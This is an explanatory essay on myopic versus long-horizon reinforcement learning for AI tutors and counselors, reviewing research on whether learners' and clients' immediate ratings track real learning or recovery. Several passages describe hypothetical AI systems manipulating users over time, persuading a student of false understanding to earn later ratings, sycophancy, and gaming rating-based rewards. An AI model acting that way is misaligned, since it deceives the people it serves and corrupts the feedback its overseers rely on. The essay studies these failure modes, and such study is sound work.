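# Beneficial Long-Term Influence on People and the Limits of Short-Horizon AI Training

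## What does short-horizon training rule out?

Teaching, psychotherapy and health coaching all aim to change someone. A maths teacher wants a student to be able to do next month what they cannot do today, and a therapist wants a client to feel and act differently long after the sessions stop. People now also seek this kind of help from AI systems, mostly chatbots built on large language models (programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of writing). How such a system treats people depends partly on its training, especially on how far into the future the training counts the results of the system's actions.

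Some safety researchers have argued for training AI systems over short horizons. If a system gains nothing from a person's later reactions, training gives it no reason to influence the person over several weeks to make those reactions more favorable. But a short horizon also removes a reason to teach a course of lessons, which influences a person over several weeks too.

### Two training objectives

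Chatbots usually go through a stage of reinforcement learning. The model tries out responses, each response gets a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls the source of the reward the overseer. The overseer may be a user tapping a thumbs-up, a hired rater, a subject expert, or a second model that imitates such people's ratings. When the scores are based on people's judgments, directly or through such a model, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

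A conversation has many turns, so the developer has to decide which rewards count toward which action. Write r₀ for the reward on the current action, r₁ for the reward one step later, and so on. The ordinary objective is to make the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight later rewards get. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90 percent of its full value, and a reward two steps away counts for 81 percent. The horizon is how far ahead the sum counts rewards. Under the ordinary objective, an action that lowers r₀ can still be the best choice if it raises r₁ and r₂ enough.

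The myopic objective keeps the first term and drops the rest:

r₀

This is the same as setting γ to 0: each action gets credit only for its own immediate reward. The short horizon applies to the training signal, so a model trained this way can still hold a conversation of a hundred turns and behave coherently over time. As Farquhar and colleagues point out, language models that learned only to predict the next fragment of text still write coherent paragraphs.

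Myopic training is also common. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes a widely adopted form of RLHF in which the model is given a conversation so far, writes one reply, and is trained only on feedback on that reply. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025) note in *Iterative Policy Optimization* that most of the widely used RLHF software targets single turns.

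### The case for a short horizon

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a news recommender rewarded for how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can improve either by predicting better or by changing its users so that they become easier to predict. Changing a user helps only with later predictions, so a learner credited with just its immediate reward gains nothing from it.

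In *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), a content-selecting algorithm has an incentive to control a user's opinion only if the content affects the opinion and the changed opinion then affects the algorithm's objective. Under myopic training, content can still affect opinions, but a changed opinion that matters only later doesn't affect the objective. Training on a sum of rewards restores that effect. According to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), a system trained this way has an incentive to influence users now so that later rewards are easier to get.

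A system with an incentive to change people may never learn to act on it. Removing the incentive doesn't rule out influence either, because a myopically trained system may still change people by accident. Krueger and colleagues think that allowing such accidental change is often better than training a system to hold people's preferences fixed, because preferences also change in response to good arguments and evidence.

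Setting the discount factor γ to 0 also doesn't reliably make a learner myopic. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round, so a myopic learner should always defect. The plain algorithms almost always did, except for Q-learning, which kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs. But when the researchers added an outer loop that periodically replaced the worst-scoring learners with copies of the best, the other algorithms often cooperated too. These are toy experiments, but the same concern applies to commercial chatbots. A company that compares versions of its chatbot on monthly retention and ships the winner is arguably running an outer loop by hand.

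A model fails this test if it accepts a small loss now for a larger gain later, which is also a fair description of teaching.

### A tutor with three choices

Suppose a student is stuck on an algebra problem and asks an AI tutor for help. The student rates the reply from 0 to 10 and takes an exam at the end of term, marked on the same scale. The tutor can tell the student the answer, which earns a rating of 8 and leads to an exam score of 4. Or it can ask a question that makes the student find the next step, which earns a rating of 5 and leads to an exam score of 9. All the numbers are invented. The exam counts as one step away, and γ is 0.9.

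Under the myopic objective, telling scores 8 and asking scores 5, so training favors telling. Under the ordinary objective with γ = 0.9, telling scores 8 + 0.9 × 4 = 11.6 and asking scores 5 + 0.9 × 9 = 13.1, so training favors asking. The switch happens at γ = 0.6; below that, the exam counts too little to offset the three rating points lost at the start. Collecting more ratings would not help the myopic tutor, because it would only make the estimates of 8 and 5 more precise. If students happened to enjoy the question more than the answer, myopic training would favor asking, but for a reason unrelated to learning.

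In therapy, too, a client who spends the second session talking about something they have avoided for years may rate that session badly but be glad of it by the tenth.

A third option for the tutor is to persuade the student that they already understand. The student came for help and is a little annoyed, so the immediate rating is again 5. Over the term, the student comes to believe it. When the school asks for a rating of the tutor just before the exam, the student gives it a 9, but then scores 3 on the exam. On the same end-of-term rating, telling earns a 4 and asking an 8. The developer can now choose either the exam score or the end-of-term rating as the reward.

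| Action | Rating now | Exam score | End-of-term rating | Myopic total | Total using exam | Total using end-of-term rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the answer | 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Ask a question | 5 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 13.1 | 12.2 |
| Persuade | 5 | 3 | 9 | 5 | 7.7 | 13.1 |

When the later reward is the exam, asking wins and persuasion comes last. When the later reward is the rating, persuasion wins by earning 5 now and 9 later, the same rewards that asking earned with the exam. The timing of the rewards therefore cannot distinguish teaching from persuasion. The exam distinguishes them in this example because it measures something that the student's confidence does not change. The myopic objective rejects both for the same reason, which is that each gives up three points today.

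*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) makes this point formally with two examples. In one, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob hates the idea, but once he becomes a conspiracy theorist he wants more. In the other, an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch, to work out. She does not want the nudge, but once she is energized she approves of it. The two cases have the same actions, rewards and transitions between states of mind. Yet most people would want the system to leave Bob alone, and many would want it to nudge Diana (though the paper concedes that this could be paternalistic). A general rule based only on this mathematical structure must treat both cases alike, so if those intuitions are right, it gets one of them wrong.

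One could object that the mathematics leaves out whatever makes the cases different. Carroll and colleagues grant that the argument depends partly on this omission, but reply that in practice it will be very hard to elicit everything morally relevant from people and include it in a reward. That seems right for tutoring too. In the example, persuasion differs from teaching because it gives the student a false belief, which neither column of ratings records. Definitions of manipulation are meant to supply what the ratings leave out.

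### What changes as the horizon grows

Earlier researchers disagreed about whether short horizons protect against unwanted influence. Some recommended them, some produced examples of unwanted influence at a horizon of a single step, and some reported that a longer horizon could remove it. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects.

The training horizon limits which kinds of influence a system can learn. If a kind of influence takes at least ten steps, a system with a horizon of five steps cannot carry it out during training, so training cannot reinforce it. The paper gives both teaching a user a complex concept and manipulating a user's preferences as examples of such influence.

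The horizon also determines whether influencing a person earns more reward than doing nothing. In Bob's case, doing nothing earns 10 points a step. The first push toward conspiracy theories earns −100, because Bob still objects, and each later one earns +100. Over two steps, pushing earns 0 in total and doing nothing earns 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, so influence becomes the best choice. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for simple cases where a person has two possible states of mind and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the average long-run reward after the change is higher than the best the system could get without it, then some horizon is long enough to make causing the change optimal. The theorem applies whether or not the change is good for the person, so it covers a student who learns to enjoy algebra as well as Bob.

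However, a short horizon can also hide harm that a longer one would reveal. The paper's example is a recommender that can show a user either clickbait or ordinary news. Clickbait brings in more reward at first, but it leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, and later rewards are lower. If the user still trusts the system, clickbait earns the most reward over a horizon of one step, but ordinary news earns more over a longer horizon because the total includes the later loss. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

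The longer horizon that discourages clickbait may also let a recommender learn slower strategies, such as building up an addictive habit of use. The paper presents this as a hypothetical and says that whether real recommenders discover such strategies is an empirical question. A longer horizon also helps only if the harm eventually affects the reward. If a student fails the exam but keeps giving the tutor high ratings, training on those ratings would not penalize the tutor, however long the horizon.

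Because the three effects can combine, there is no single safe horizon length. In one of the paper's constructed examples, an influence is impossible with a horizon of one step, possible but suboptimal from two to five, optimal from six to fifteen, and suboptimal again from sixteen on.

So a short horizon rules out learning to influence people for the sake of later reward, but not influence that is rewarded immediately. If the student in the tutor example were delighted to hear that they already understand and rated the reply 9, the myopic objective would favor persuasion over both alternatives. This is sycophancy, unjustified agreement or praise that pleases the person giving the feedback, and Farquhar and colleagues say their short-horizon method cannot solve it when it happens within a single response. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a reproduction of one of their experiments,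 similarly notes that myopia in general is insufficient on its own when a bad strategy yields an immediate reward.

### A short horizon with a farsighted judge

In the example, the immediate reward was the student's own rating, but the myopic objective does not require that. An experienced teacher could instead read each reply as soon as the tutor has written it and score how much it is likely to help the student by the end of term. If the teacher gives telling a 4, asking a 9 and persuasion a 2, myopic training now selects asking, although its horizon is still a single step.

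Farquhar and colleagues build their method on this combination. They call the teacher's kind of score non-myopic approval, an immediate reward based on a forecast of how useful an action will be later. Because the overseer makes the forecast, training can favor only the slow-acting methods that the overseer expects to work. The AI also still has an incentive to make a reply look more useful than it is.

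A developer could also do the opposite and train on the sum of a student's thumbs-ups over a term. The horizon would then be long, but each thumbs-up would reflect only how the student felt at that moment. Persuasion won in the table under nearly the same conditions.

It can be hard to tell from the outside which combination a developer is using, because long-horizon training can be done with single-turn tools, as Jiang and colleagues show. The developer deploys a model, records whole conversations and their outcomes (such as whether the customer bought something), and calculates the total reward that followed each reply. A second model then learns to predict that total from the conversation so far and a candidate reply. The developer uses this prediction as the immediate reward in a standard single-turn training run, then deploys the new model and repeats the cycle. If the predictor is accurate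 and the new model's replies score at least as well as the old model's at every point in a conversation, the new model's expected total reward over whole conversations is also at least as high. In six simulated negotiation settings, the method beat both single-turn and multi-turn alternatives.

The score in that procedure reflects later outcomes, even though each training step looks myopic because it involves only one reply and one score. Carroll and colleagues describe the same effect in recommenders that greedily pick the video predicted to lead to the longest viewing session. With accurate predictions and repeated retraining on fresh data, such a system converges on what long-horizon training would have produced, so they suggest treating the horizon of the longest-range measure it optimizes as its real horizon.

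The protection therefore depends on where the immediate score comes from. In the example, the teacher scores a reply without waiting to see how it affects the student. If the score came instead from a predictor fitted to earlier students' end-of-term ratings, persuasion would immediately receive its full 13.1, and training with a one-step horizon would select it.

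## Do students' ratings show what they have learned?

In the algebra example, the student gave the tutor an 8 for telling the answer and a 5 for asking a question. Those numbers were made up, but students in a real experiment ranked two ways of teaching physics in the same order.

### The same physics class, taught two ways

*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in two introductory physics courses at Harvard. In the twelfth week of each course, the researchers randomly split the students into two groups. One group heard a polished lecture, in which the instructor explained the material and solved example problems while the students copied the solutions onto a handout. The other group, taught with a form of active learning, had the same slides and handout but tried each problem in small groups before the instructor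 showed the solution. At the next class, on a new topic, the groups swapped methods, so every student experienced both and each instructor taught both ways.

At the end of each class, students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class" and then took a 12-question test. A researcher who had not seen the slides wrote the tests from a list of learning objectives. Of 157 students, 149 took part in full.

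Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test after the active class than after the lecture, but their feeling of having learned was 0.56 standard deviations lower. If scores follow a bell curve, the first difference would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 68th, and the second would move an average rating down to about the 29th. The pattern was the same for both topics. Students still felt they learned something in the active class, but they were more likely to want all their physics courses taught like the lecture.

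Training an AI tutor on these ratings would therefore have pushed it toward lecturing. However, the experiment didn't measure what students remembered a month later, because they took the test minutes after each class. The lectures also included less student activity than the course normally did, and the active classes included more, so the two differed more than they would in ordinary teaching.

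### Why fluent teaching feels like learning

Deslauriers and colleagues think students mistake a smooth explanation for their own understanding. A good lecturer makes each step look obvious, so students who follow along get no chance to discover that they couldn't have come up with it themselves. They would discover this immediately if they tried the problem before hearing the explanation.

In interviews with 17 of the students, 15 called the active classes disjointed compared with the lecture, and 14 mentioned frustration or confusion. All but one found the lecture more enjoyable and easier to follow. In the survey, students who rated the instructor as more effective at teaching also felt that they had learned more, and once the researchers controlled for this rating, the teaching method no longer predicted the feeling of learning. Students said in further interviews that by "effective"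 they mostly meant clear, organized and smoothly delivered.

That correlation could arise partly because students who feel they learned a lot credit the instructor. But Deslauriers and colleagues also cite a laboratory experiment that varied only the delivery. Students watched a five-minute video of either a fluent speaker or one who avoided eye contact and spoke unclearly. Those who watched the second speaker expected to remember less, but they remembered as much as the others.

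Beginners may be especially likely to misjudge how much they have learned. In the Harvard data, the feeling of learning correlated more strongly with test scores among students who already knew more physics. If that holds generally, the students who most need a tutor are also the least able to tell whether one is helping them.

### Desirable difficulties

The psychologists Elizabeth and Robert Bjork use the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make practice harder but improve what a person can do later. Researchers have studied three of these conditions in many experiments.

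Spacing means spreading practice on the same material over time instead of doing it all at once. Learners forget a little between sessions, so they struggle and make mistakes when they return to the material. In *Optimising Learning Using Flashcards* (2009), Nate Kornell found that spacing worked better than cramming for 90 percent of participants, yet after the first session 72 percent believed cramming had worked better.

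Retrieval practice means recalling material from memory instead of rereading it. Rereading feels easy because the answer is on the page, while trying to recall it exposes the gaps. In *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006), Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students either read a passage repeatedly or read it once and then practice recalling it. The rereaders remembered more after five minutes (83 percent against 71 percent) but less after a week (40 percent against 61 percent), although they had been the more confident group.

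Interleaving means mixing different types of problem, so that students have to work out which method to use for each one. This takes longer and produces more errors than doing a block of twenty problems of one type, where they know the method before reading the question, but exams also require students to choose the method. Doug Rohrer and Kelli Taylor tested interleaving with geometry problems in *The Shuffling of Mathematics Problems Improves Learning* (2007). During practice, students solved 89 percent of the problems in blocks and 60 percent in mixed sets. On a test a week later, students who had practiced in blocks solved 20 percent, while those who had practiced with mixed sets solved 63 percent.

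In all these cases, a rating collected during practice would probably favor the worse method. But difficulty helps only if the learner can overcome it. A beginner who can't solve any of the mixed problems gets little from them, and an explanation can also be difficult because it is confusing. A low rating can result from useful effort or from bad teaching, so a developer can't fix the problem by rewarding low ratings.

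### Do better-rated teachers produce better students?

Universities have collected student ratings for decades, and researchers have compared them with achievement. Researchers usually take a large course with many sections, taught by different teachers but given the same final exam, and check whether sections with better-rated teachers score higher.

Peter Cohen's *Student Ratings of Instruction and Student Achievement* (1981) combined studies of 68 such courses and found an average correlation of 0.43 between a teacher's overall rating and the section's achievement. That is substantial on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. However, *Meta-analysis of Faculty's Teaching Effectiveness* (2017), by Bob Uttl, Carmela White and Daniela Gonzalez, found that this high average came from small studies, while large ones showed little or no relation. With newer studies added,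 it found no significant correlation.

An exam at the end of the same course may also measure learning too early. In *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (2010), Scott Carrell and James West used records from the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random and requires them to take follow-on courses. Professors whose students did well in the introductory course got better ratings, but those whose students did better in the later courses got worse ratings. In *Evaluating Students' Evaluations of Professors* (2014), Michela Braga, Marco Paccagnella and Mario Pellizzari found a similar negative relation between ratings and performance in later courses at Bocconi University in Italy.

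These last two studies are the most informative of the group because students were randomly assigned to professors, so better students could not pick the better-liked ones. They suggest that higher ratings can go with better scores on the next exam but worse results in the next course, though neither study shows that students always give good teachers low ratings.

### AI help, with the AI and without it

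The equivalent test for an AI tutor is to let people practice with the system and then take it away. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports such a test with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in the fall of 2023. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students worked on practice problems, and then they took a closed-book exam on similar problems. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three groups, which differed in what students could use during practice. The first group had only their books and notes. The second also had GPT Base, a chat interface to OpenAI's GPT-4 much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had instructions to give hints and withhold the answer, as well as correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes.

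Students without AI averaged 28 percent on the practice problems. GPT Base raised that by 14 percentage points and GPT Tutor by 36, relative gains of 48 and 127 percent. On the exam, students without AI averaged 32 percent. Those who had used GPT Base scored 5 percentage points lower, a relative drop of 17 percent. Those who had used GPT Tutor scored about the same as the group without AI.

When the researchers asked GPT Base for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51 percent of the time. But on problems where it erred more, its users did much worse in practice and only slightly worse, if at all, on the matching exam problem. Bastani and colleagues conclude that the main trouble was students asking for answers instead of working them out. Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor gave hints and had the correct solutions, so the experiment does not show how much the hints alone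 contributed.

After each exam, students answered questions about the session. GPT Base users did not think they had learned less or done worse than students without AI. GPT Tutor users thought they had done better, although they had not. GPT Base users said they would give up over two minutes more of exam time for the AI's help than students without AI would, and GPT Tutor users almost four minutes more. This is a reasonable trade for a student who wants a good mark, since the AI would help during the exam. A student can therefore sensibly want to return to a tool that has taught them less than a textbook would have.

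The students' opinions were of some use. Students valued practice with GPT Tutor more than with GPT Base, so a developer choosing between the two based on these answers might well have picked the less harmful one. Perhaps students just liked getting correct help.

Adults learning for work reported their learning more accurately in a smaller experiment. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. The AI group averaged 50 percent and the other group 67 percent, according to InfoQ (2026), a software news site. The AI group wasn't significantly faster at the tasks, partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant.

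Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four participants who handed all the coding over to it averaged 39 percent, while seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65 percent. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so the more interested programmers may have asked better questions.

In this experiment, the group without AI learned more and reported learning more. Some AI users wrote that they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. Participants answered after the quiz, which could have shown them what they didn't know, although Bastani's students also answered after an exam and GPT Base users still didn't notice a loss. The programmers' years of experience in a related skill may have made them better judges, as prior knowledge of physics seemed to do at Harvard. Neither experiment tested that explanation.

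Learners may also lose some willingness to keep trying. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments of about 15 minutes each. One group practiced with an AI assistant that already had the solution to each problem, and the other practiced without AI. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three test problems. Participants could skip any problem, and neither skipping nor a wrong answer affected their pay.

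| Experiment | Solved after AI practice | Solved after unaided practice | Skipped after AI practice | Skipped after unaided practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the gap. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, but a weak participant with AI could get three right by copying answers. The second experiment instead screened people with a test before the practice. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In that experiment, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65 percent of the test problems. Those who had asked for hints solved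 76 percent, about the same as people who had practiced without AI. Again, participants chose how to use the assistant, so the hints may not have caused the difference.

The drop also doesn't necessarily mean that AI damaged any skill. It could instead reflect a lack of practice, since people who copied answers hadn't worked through up to a dozen problems themselves, as the unaided group had just done. Either way, the AI group looked better off until it lost access to the assistant. Liu and colleagues report no measure of what participants believed they had learned, so their results can't show whether people noticed.

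### What a student's rating can reward

Students can tell whether an explanation was clear to them, whether the tutor was polite and whether they want to come back. These things matter because a student who finds a tutor rude or incomprehensible may stop using it and so learn nothing from it. Enthusiasm can also be the purpose of a lesson. McCarty told The Hechinger Report that he lectures much more in a course meant to inspire students than in one meant to teach them to solve physics problems.

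A rating given during or just after a lesson cannot reliably reward learning. It can do so when learning happens to feel good, or when the student is experienced enough to judge. When effort feels like failure, it can reward lessons that teach less. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, expect short-term ratings to favor AI behavior that saves effort or makes users feel more capable, whether or not it strengthens their abilities. The experiments here support that concern, although none involved training a model on students' ratings. A developer could instead train on test results, but that has its own difficulties. Therapists' clients face a related problem when a useful session is distressing.

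Students might be able to learn to rate difficulty more fairly. Deslauriers and colleagues tried to teach this near the start of another physics course. The instructor spent 20 minutes presenting the evidence for active learning and explaining that a smooth lecture can create a false feeling of learning. By the end of the semester, over 65 percent of students said that their view of active learning's effectiveness had significantly improved, and 75 percent said that the presentation had helped them feel more favorable toward it. There was no comparison group, and students might have come to like the method anyway as they got used to it. Their answers also don't show whether they rated particular lessons more accurately.

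An AI tutor could raise its ratings by telling students "if this feels hard, you are learning." It would then get more credit for a well-chosen problem, but also for a muddled explanation. Deslauriers and colleagues also advise instructors to give a test as early as possible, so that students can compare how much they felt they learned with how much they did. Students can then see whether a hard lesson worked, and have a reason to rate it highly if it did.

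## Do clients' session ratings show whether therapy is working?

A therapist usually can't test at the end of a session whether it helped, because the things a client hopes to do, such as sleeping through the night or going back to work, happen outside the session and often weeks later. The therapist can, however, ask right away what the client thought of the session. Psychologists have written several short questionnaires for this, and a developer who wanted immediate feedback on an AI counselor would probably start with one of them.

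### What clients rate

The Session Rating Scale takes less than a minute. At the end of a session, the client marks a point on each of four 10-centimeter lines to rate the relationship with the therapist, the goals and topics, the therapist's approach and the session overall. The total score ranges from 0 to 40.

The Working Alliance Inventory measures similar things in more detail. The psychologist Edward Bordin defined the working alliance as the bond between client and therapist, together with their agreement on goals and tasks. Clients rate statements such as "My therapist and I respect each other."

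The Session Evaluation Questionnaire consists of pairs of opposite adjectives on a seven-point scale. Some pairs, such as shallow–deep and worthless–valuable, measure depth, and others, such as rough–smooth and tense–relaxed, measure smoothness. Northern Arizona University's *Session Rating Form* (2012) describes a smooth session as one where "I felt comfortable" and a deep session as one where "we got to the heart of things."

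In *Evaluation and description in measures of psychotherapy session impact on clients*, Stiles, Reynolds and colleagues (1994) analyzed 2,414 sessions with 218 clients and found that ratings of depth (how valuable a session was) and smoothness (how comfortable it was) were independent. A client's comfort therefore reveals little about whether the client found the session valuable. A developer who asked only "how was your session?" would get a single answer that mixed the two.

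Depth looks like the better reward, but a depth rating is still the client's opinion, and a client can find a session profound without getting better. In *Correlations of session evaluations with treatment outcome* (1990), 40 clients rated 16 sessions each, and their ratings did not show the expected correlations with improvement. Ratings by one of the two main therapists did correlate strongly with improvement, but the other therapist's did not.

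Symptom and functioning measures cover the client's life rather than the session. On the Outcome Rating Scale, clients mark four lines to show how they have been doing personally, in close relationships, socially and overall since the last session. The Beck Depression Inventory covers symptoms such as sadness, guilt and poor sleep. Both are self-reports, like session ratings, but a client who likes the therapist can still report sleeping badly.

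### How much the alliance predicts

Clients who report a better alliance with their therapist tend to improve more. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) combined 295 studies with about 30,000 clients and found a correlation of 0.278 between alliance and outcome. Earlier meta-analyses had found correlations between 0.21 and 0.28. The correlation was almost the same for internet therapy, and only 2 percent of the studies found a negative one.

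Squaring the correlation of 0.278 gives about 0.08, which means that differences in alliance account for about 8 percent of the variation in outcome. Many developers train on comparisons between pairs, so a pairwise version of this result may also be useful. If both measures follow bell curves, then in a random pair of clients, the one with the better alliance also has the better outcome about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

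Eight percent isn't trivial for a single factor, given how much else affects recovery. But the correlation comes from therapists who weren't being trained to maximize ratings. An AI system trained to do so could find ways to raise the alliance score that are unrelated to recovery.

Part of the correlation also arises because people who feel better think more highly of their therapist. In the 2018 analysis, the correlation with outcomes was 0.22 for alliance ratings from the first five sessions and 0.30 for ratings near the end of treatment, when many clients already knew whether they had improved.

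Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues (2020), in *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms*, tracked alliance and symptoms over the first seven sessions in data on 5,350 patients. When a patient rated the alliance one standard deviation above their own average, their symptoms at the next session were 0.065 standard deviations lower. When a patient arrived with symptoms one standard deviation above their own average, they rated the alliance in that session 0.148 standard deviations lower. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the measurements were about a week apart in the first case and under an hour apart in the second. Still, a reward based on alliance would partly reflect how the client felt on arrival, which the session could not have caused. Alliance also predicted later symptoms less strongly in patients with more severe symptoms, for whom a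 developer would most want a reliable signal.

Clients' ratings may predict their other ratings better than they predict their health. Rilveria (2026), in *Whose alliance shapes whose appraisal?*, followed 54 client-therapist pairs in the Philippines for eight to ten sessions. When clients rated their alliance with the therapist higher than usual, they also rated the next session as better. Their alliance ratings did not significantly predict the therapist's view of the session or of the client's condition, but with so few pairs, the study could easily have missed small effects.

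### What happens when most scores are high

Clients rarely give low scores. In *Investigation of causes of ceiling effects on working alliance measures*, Meier (2022) examined how 316 people on parole in the United States rated their drug counselors on seven items. The average was 27 out of 35, although one might expect less warmth in a parole setting, and the parolees rated their parole officers almost as highly. When rating their counselors, 44 percent of the parolees gave the same answer to all seven items. They did this much less often when answering questions about their drug problems or moods, and those scores did not cluster near the top.

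Researchers disagree about the reason. Some blame the questionnaires or clients' politeness. Meier and a colleague had earlier suggested, after reviewing 37 studies, that many clients form an alliance with their therapist quickly and then regard it as settled. The results of *The first session is the one that counts* (del Río Olvera, Rodríguez-Mora and colleagues, 2022) fit this explanation. Among 34 patients at a Spanish university clinic, session ratings were high from the first session and stayed high while the patients' well-being changed. But the study left out anyone who attended fewer than five sessions, so it would have missed clients who disliked the first one and never returned.

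If two replies both earn the maximum rating, training can't favor the better one. A ceiling can also make training favor the worse one. Suppose a cautious counselor always earns 38 out of 40. Clients would score half of a bolder counselor's sessions 32 and the other half 46, if the scale went that high. The bolder counselor would then average 39. But the scale stops at 40, so the recorded average is (40 + 32) / 2 = 36, and training favors the cautious counselor. These numbers are invented, but the same thing can happen whenever a scale fully records how bad a session was but only partly records how good one was.

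Ratings can be informative even when they are high. Meier notes that parolees who reported better alliances, averaged across their counselor and parole officer, later used drugs less and had fewer arrests and days in jail.

### Showing the scores to therapists

Therapists mostly use session ratings to start a conversation. In the Partners for Change Outcome Management System, the client fills in the Outcome Rating Scale at the start of each session and the Session Rating Scale at the end. The therapist compares the client's progress with the progress expected of someone who started at the same level, and asks what could have gone better. A low score is useful because it gives the therapist something to fix. Training a model to maximize that score would reward it for discouraging complaints.

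Trials of this kind of feedback have had mixed results. *The short-term effect on alliance and satisfaction of using patient feedback scales* (Rise, Eriksen and colleagues, 2012) reports on 75 patients at a Norwegian psychiatric clinic who were randomly assigned to therapists who used the two scales or to treatment as usual. After six weeks, the groups did not differ in alliance or satisfaction. The trial was small and short, so it can't rule out a modest benefit.

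Four earlier trials had found that the system improved outcomes, but Rise and colleagues point out that all four trials measured those outcomes with the Outcome Rating Scale, which therapists had been discussing with their clients throughout therapy. Some clients may have reported progress partly because they knew their therapist was tracking their scores.

Larger reviews suggest that feedback has a small average benefit. *Using Progress Feedback to Improve Outcomes and Reduce Drop-out, Treatment Duration, and Deterioration* (Kim de Jong and colleagues, 2021) combined 58 studies of various feedback systems and found that feedback reduced symptoms by about 0.15 standard deviations. *The Effect of Using the Partners for Change Outcome Management System as Feedback Tool in Psychotherapy* (Ole Karkov Østergård and colleagues, 2020) reported that this system helped in counseling settings but not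 in psychiatric ones, which fits the Norwegian result.

### When treatment has to be uncomfortable

Exposure treatment shows why a client might dislike a useful session. Suppose a man has had a panic attack in an elevator and now believes he will suffocate if he gets into one. He takes the stairs and feels relieved, which makes him more likely to take them next time. Because he avoids elevators, he never finds out that he wouldn't suffocate, and his fear continues.

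In exposure therapy, the therapist helps him get in the elevator and stay long enough to test the prediction, then repeat the ride in other elevators and on his own. He could well give a low rating after the first ride. A therapist who agreed to postpone the ride would probably get a higher rating, much as chatbots can please users by agreeing with them.

Michelle Craske and colleagues argue in *Maximizing Exposure Therapy* (2014) that the client needs to learn something that competes with the old fear, which happens when the expected disaster fails to occur. They also say that neither the amount of fear during an exposure nor how much it falls by the end reliably predicts how well treatment will work. If the man is frightened but learns nothing, the session hasn't helped him, so rewarding fear would work no better than rewarding difficulty in a lesson.

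Conflict with the therapist can also be part of a useful session. Therapists call a strain in the alliance a rupture. The client may object openly, or go quiet and agree with everything. To repair the rupture, the therapist brings up the problem, listens to the complaint, accepts some of the responsibility and, if necessary, changes the plan. A client who expects disagreement to end relationships can learn that it doesn't have to.

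In *Alliance Rupture Repair* (2018), Catherine Eubanks, Christopher Muran and Jeremy Safran found a correlation of 0.29 across 11 studies between repairing ruptures in the client-therapist relationship and good outcomes. But training therapists to repair ruptures did not significantly improve outcomes in the six studies that tested it. Perhaps clients who were going to do well anyway also find it easier to make up after a disagreement with their therapist.

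Ratings are a poor measure of ruptures because a client who has withdrawn may still give a polite, high score. Flückiger and colleagues suggest in the 2020 analysis that clients who see themselves as too friendly may report strong alliances and be slow to mention problems. More specific questions could help. *Assessing the patient's affective perception of their psychotherapist* describes a questionnaire that first covers whether there was any tension or disagreement in the session, then how bad it got and how far client and therapist resolved it. The answers would distinguish a session with a repaired argument from one with no argument, while a comfort rating might only show a lower score for the session with the argument.

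Studies don't support treating distress during therapy as a sign that it is working or that it is failing. In *Does Imaginal Exposure Exacerbate PTSD Symptoms?* (2002), Edna Foa and colleagues studied 76 women who repeatedly described a traumatic memory as part of their treatment. A minority had worse symptoms for a while after starting, but they benefited about as much as the others and were no more likely to drop out.

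Adele Hayes and colleagues found in *Discontinuities and Cognitive Changes in an Exposure-Based Cognitive Therapy for Depression* (2007) that clients whose depression rose temporarily during treatment ended up less depressed. The sample was small, though, and the result partly follows from the definition, since a rise only counts as temporary if it later goes away. When a client gets worse, the therapist can't yet know whether the rise is temporary. Feedback systems treat clients who fall behind the expected course as at risk, which seems the safer assumption.

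### Clients who get worse

Some clients leave therapy worse than when they started. In *The Psychotherapy Dose-Response Effect and Its Implications for Treatment Delivery Services* (2002), Nathan Hansen, Michael Lambert and Evan Forman reported that about 8 percent of 6,072 patients in routine care in the United States had deteriorated. There was no comparison group, so this figure doesn't show how many would have got worse without therapy.

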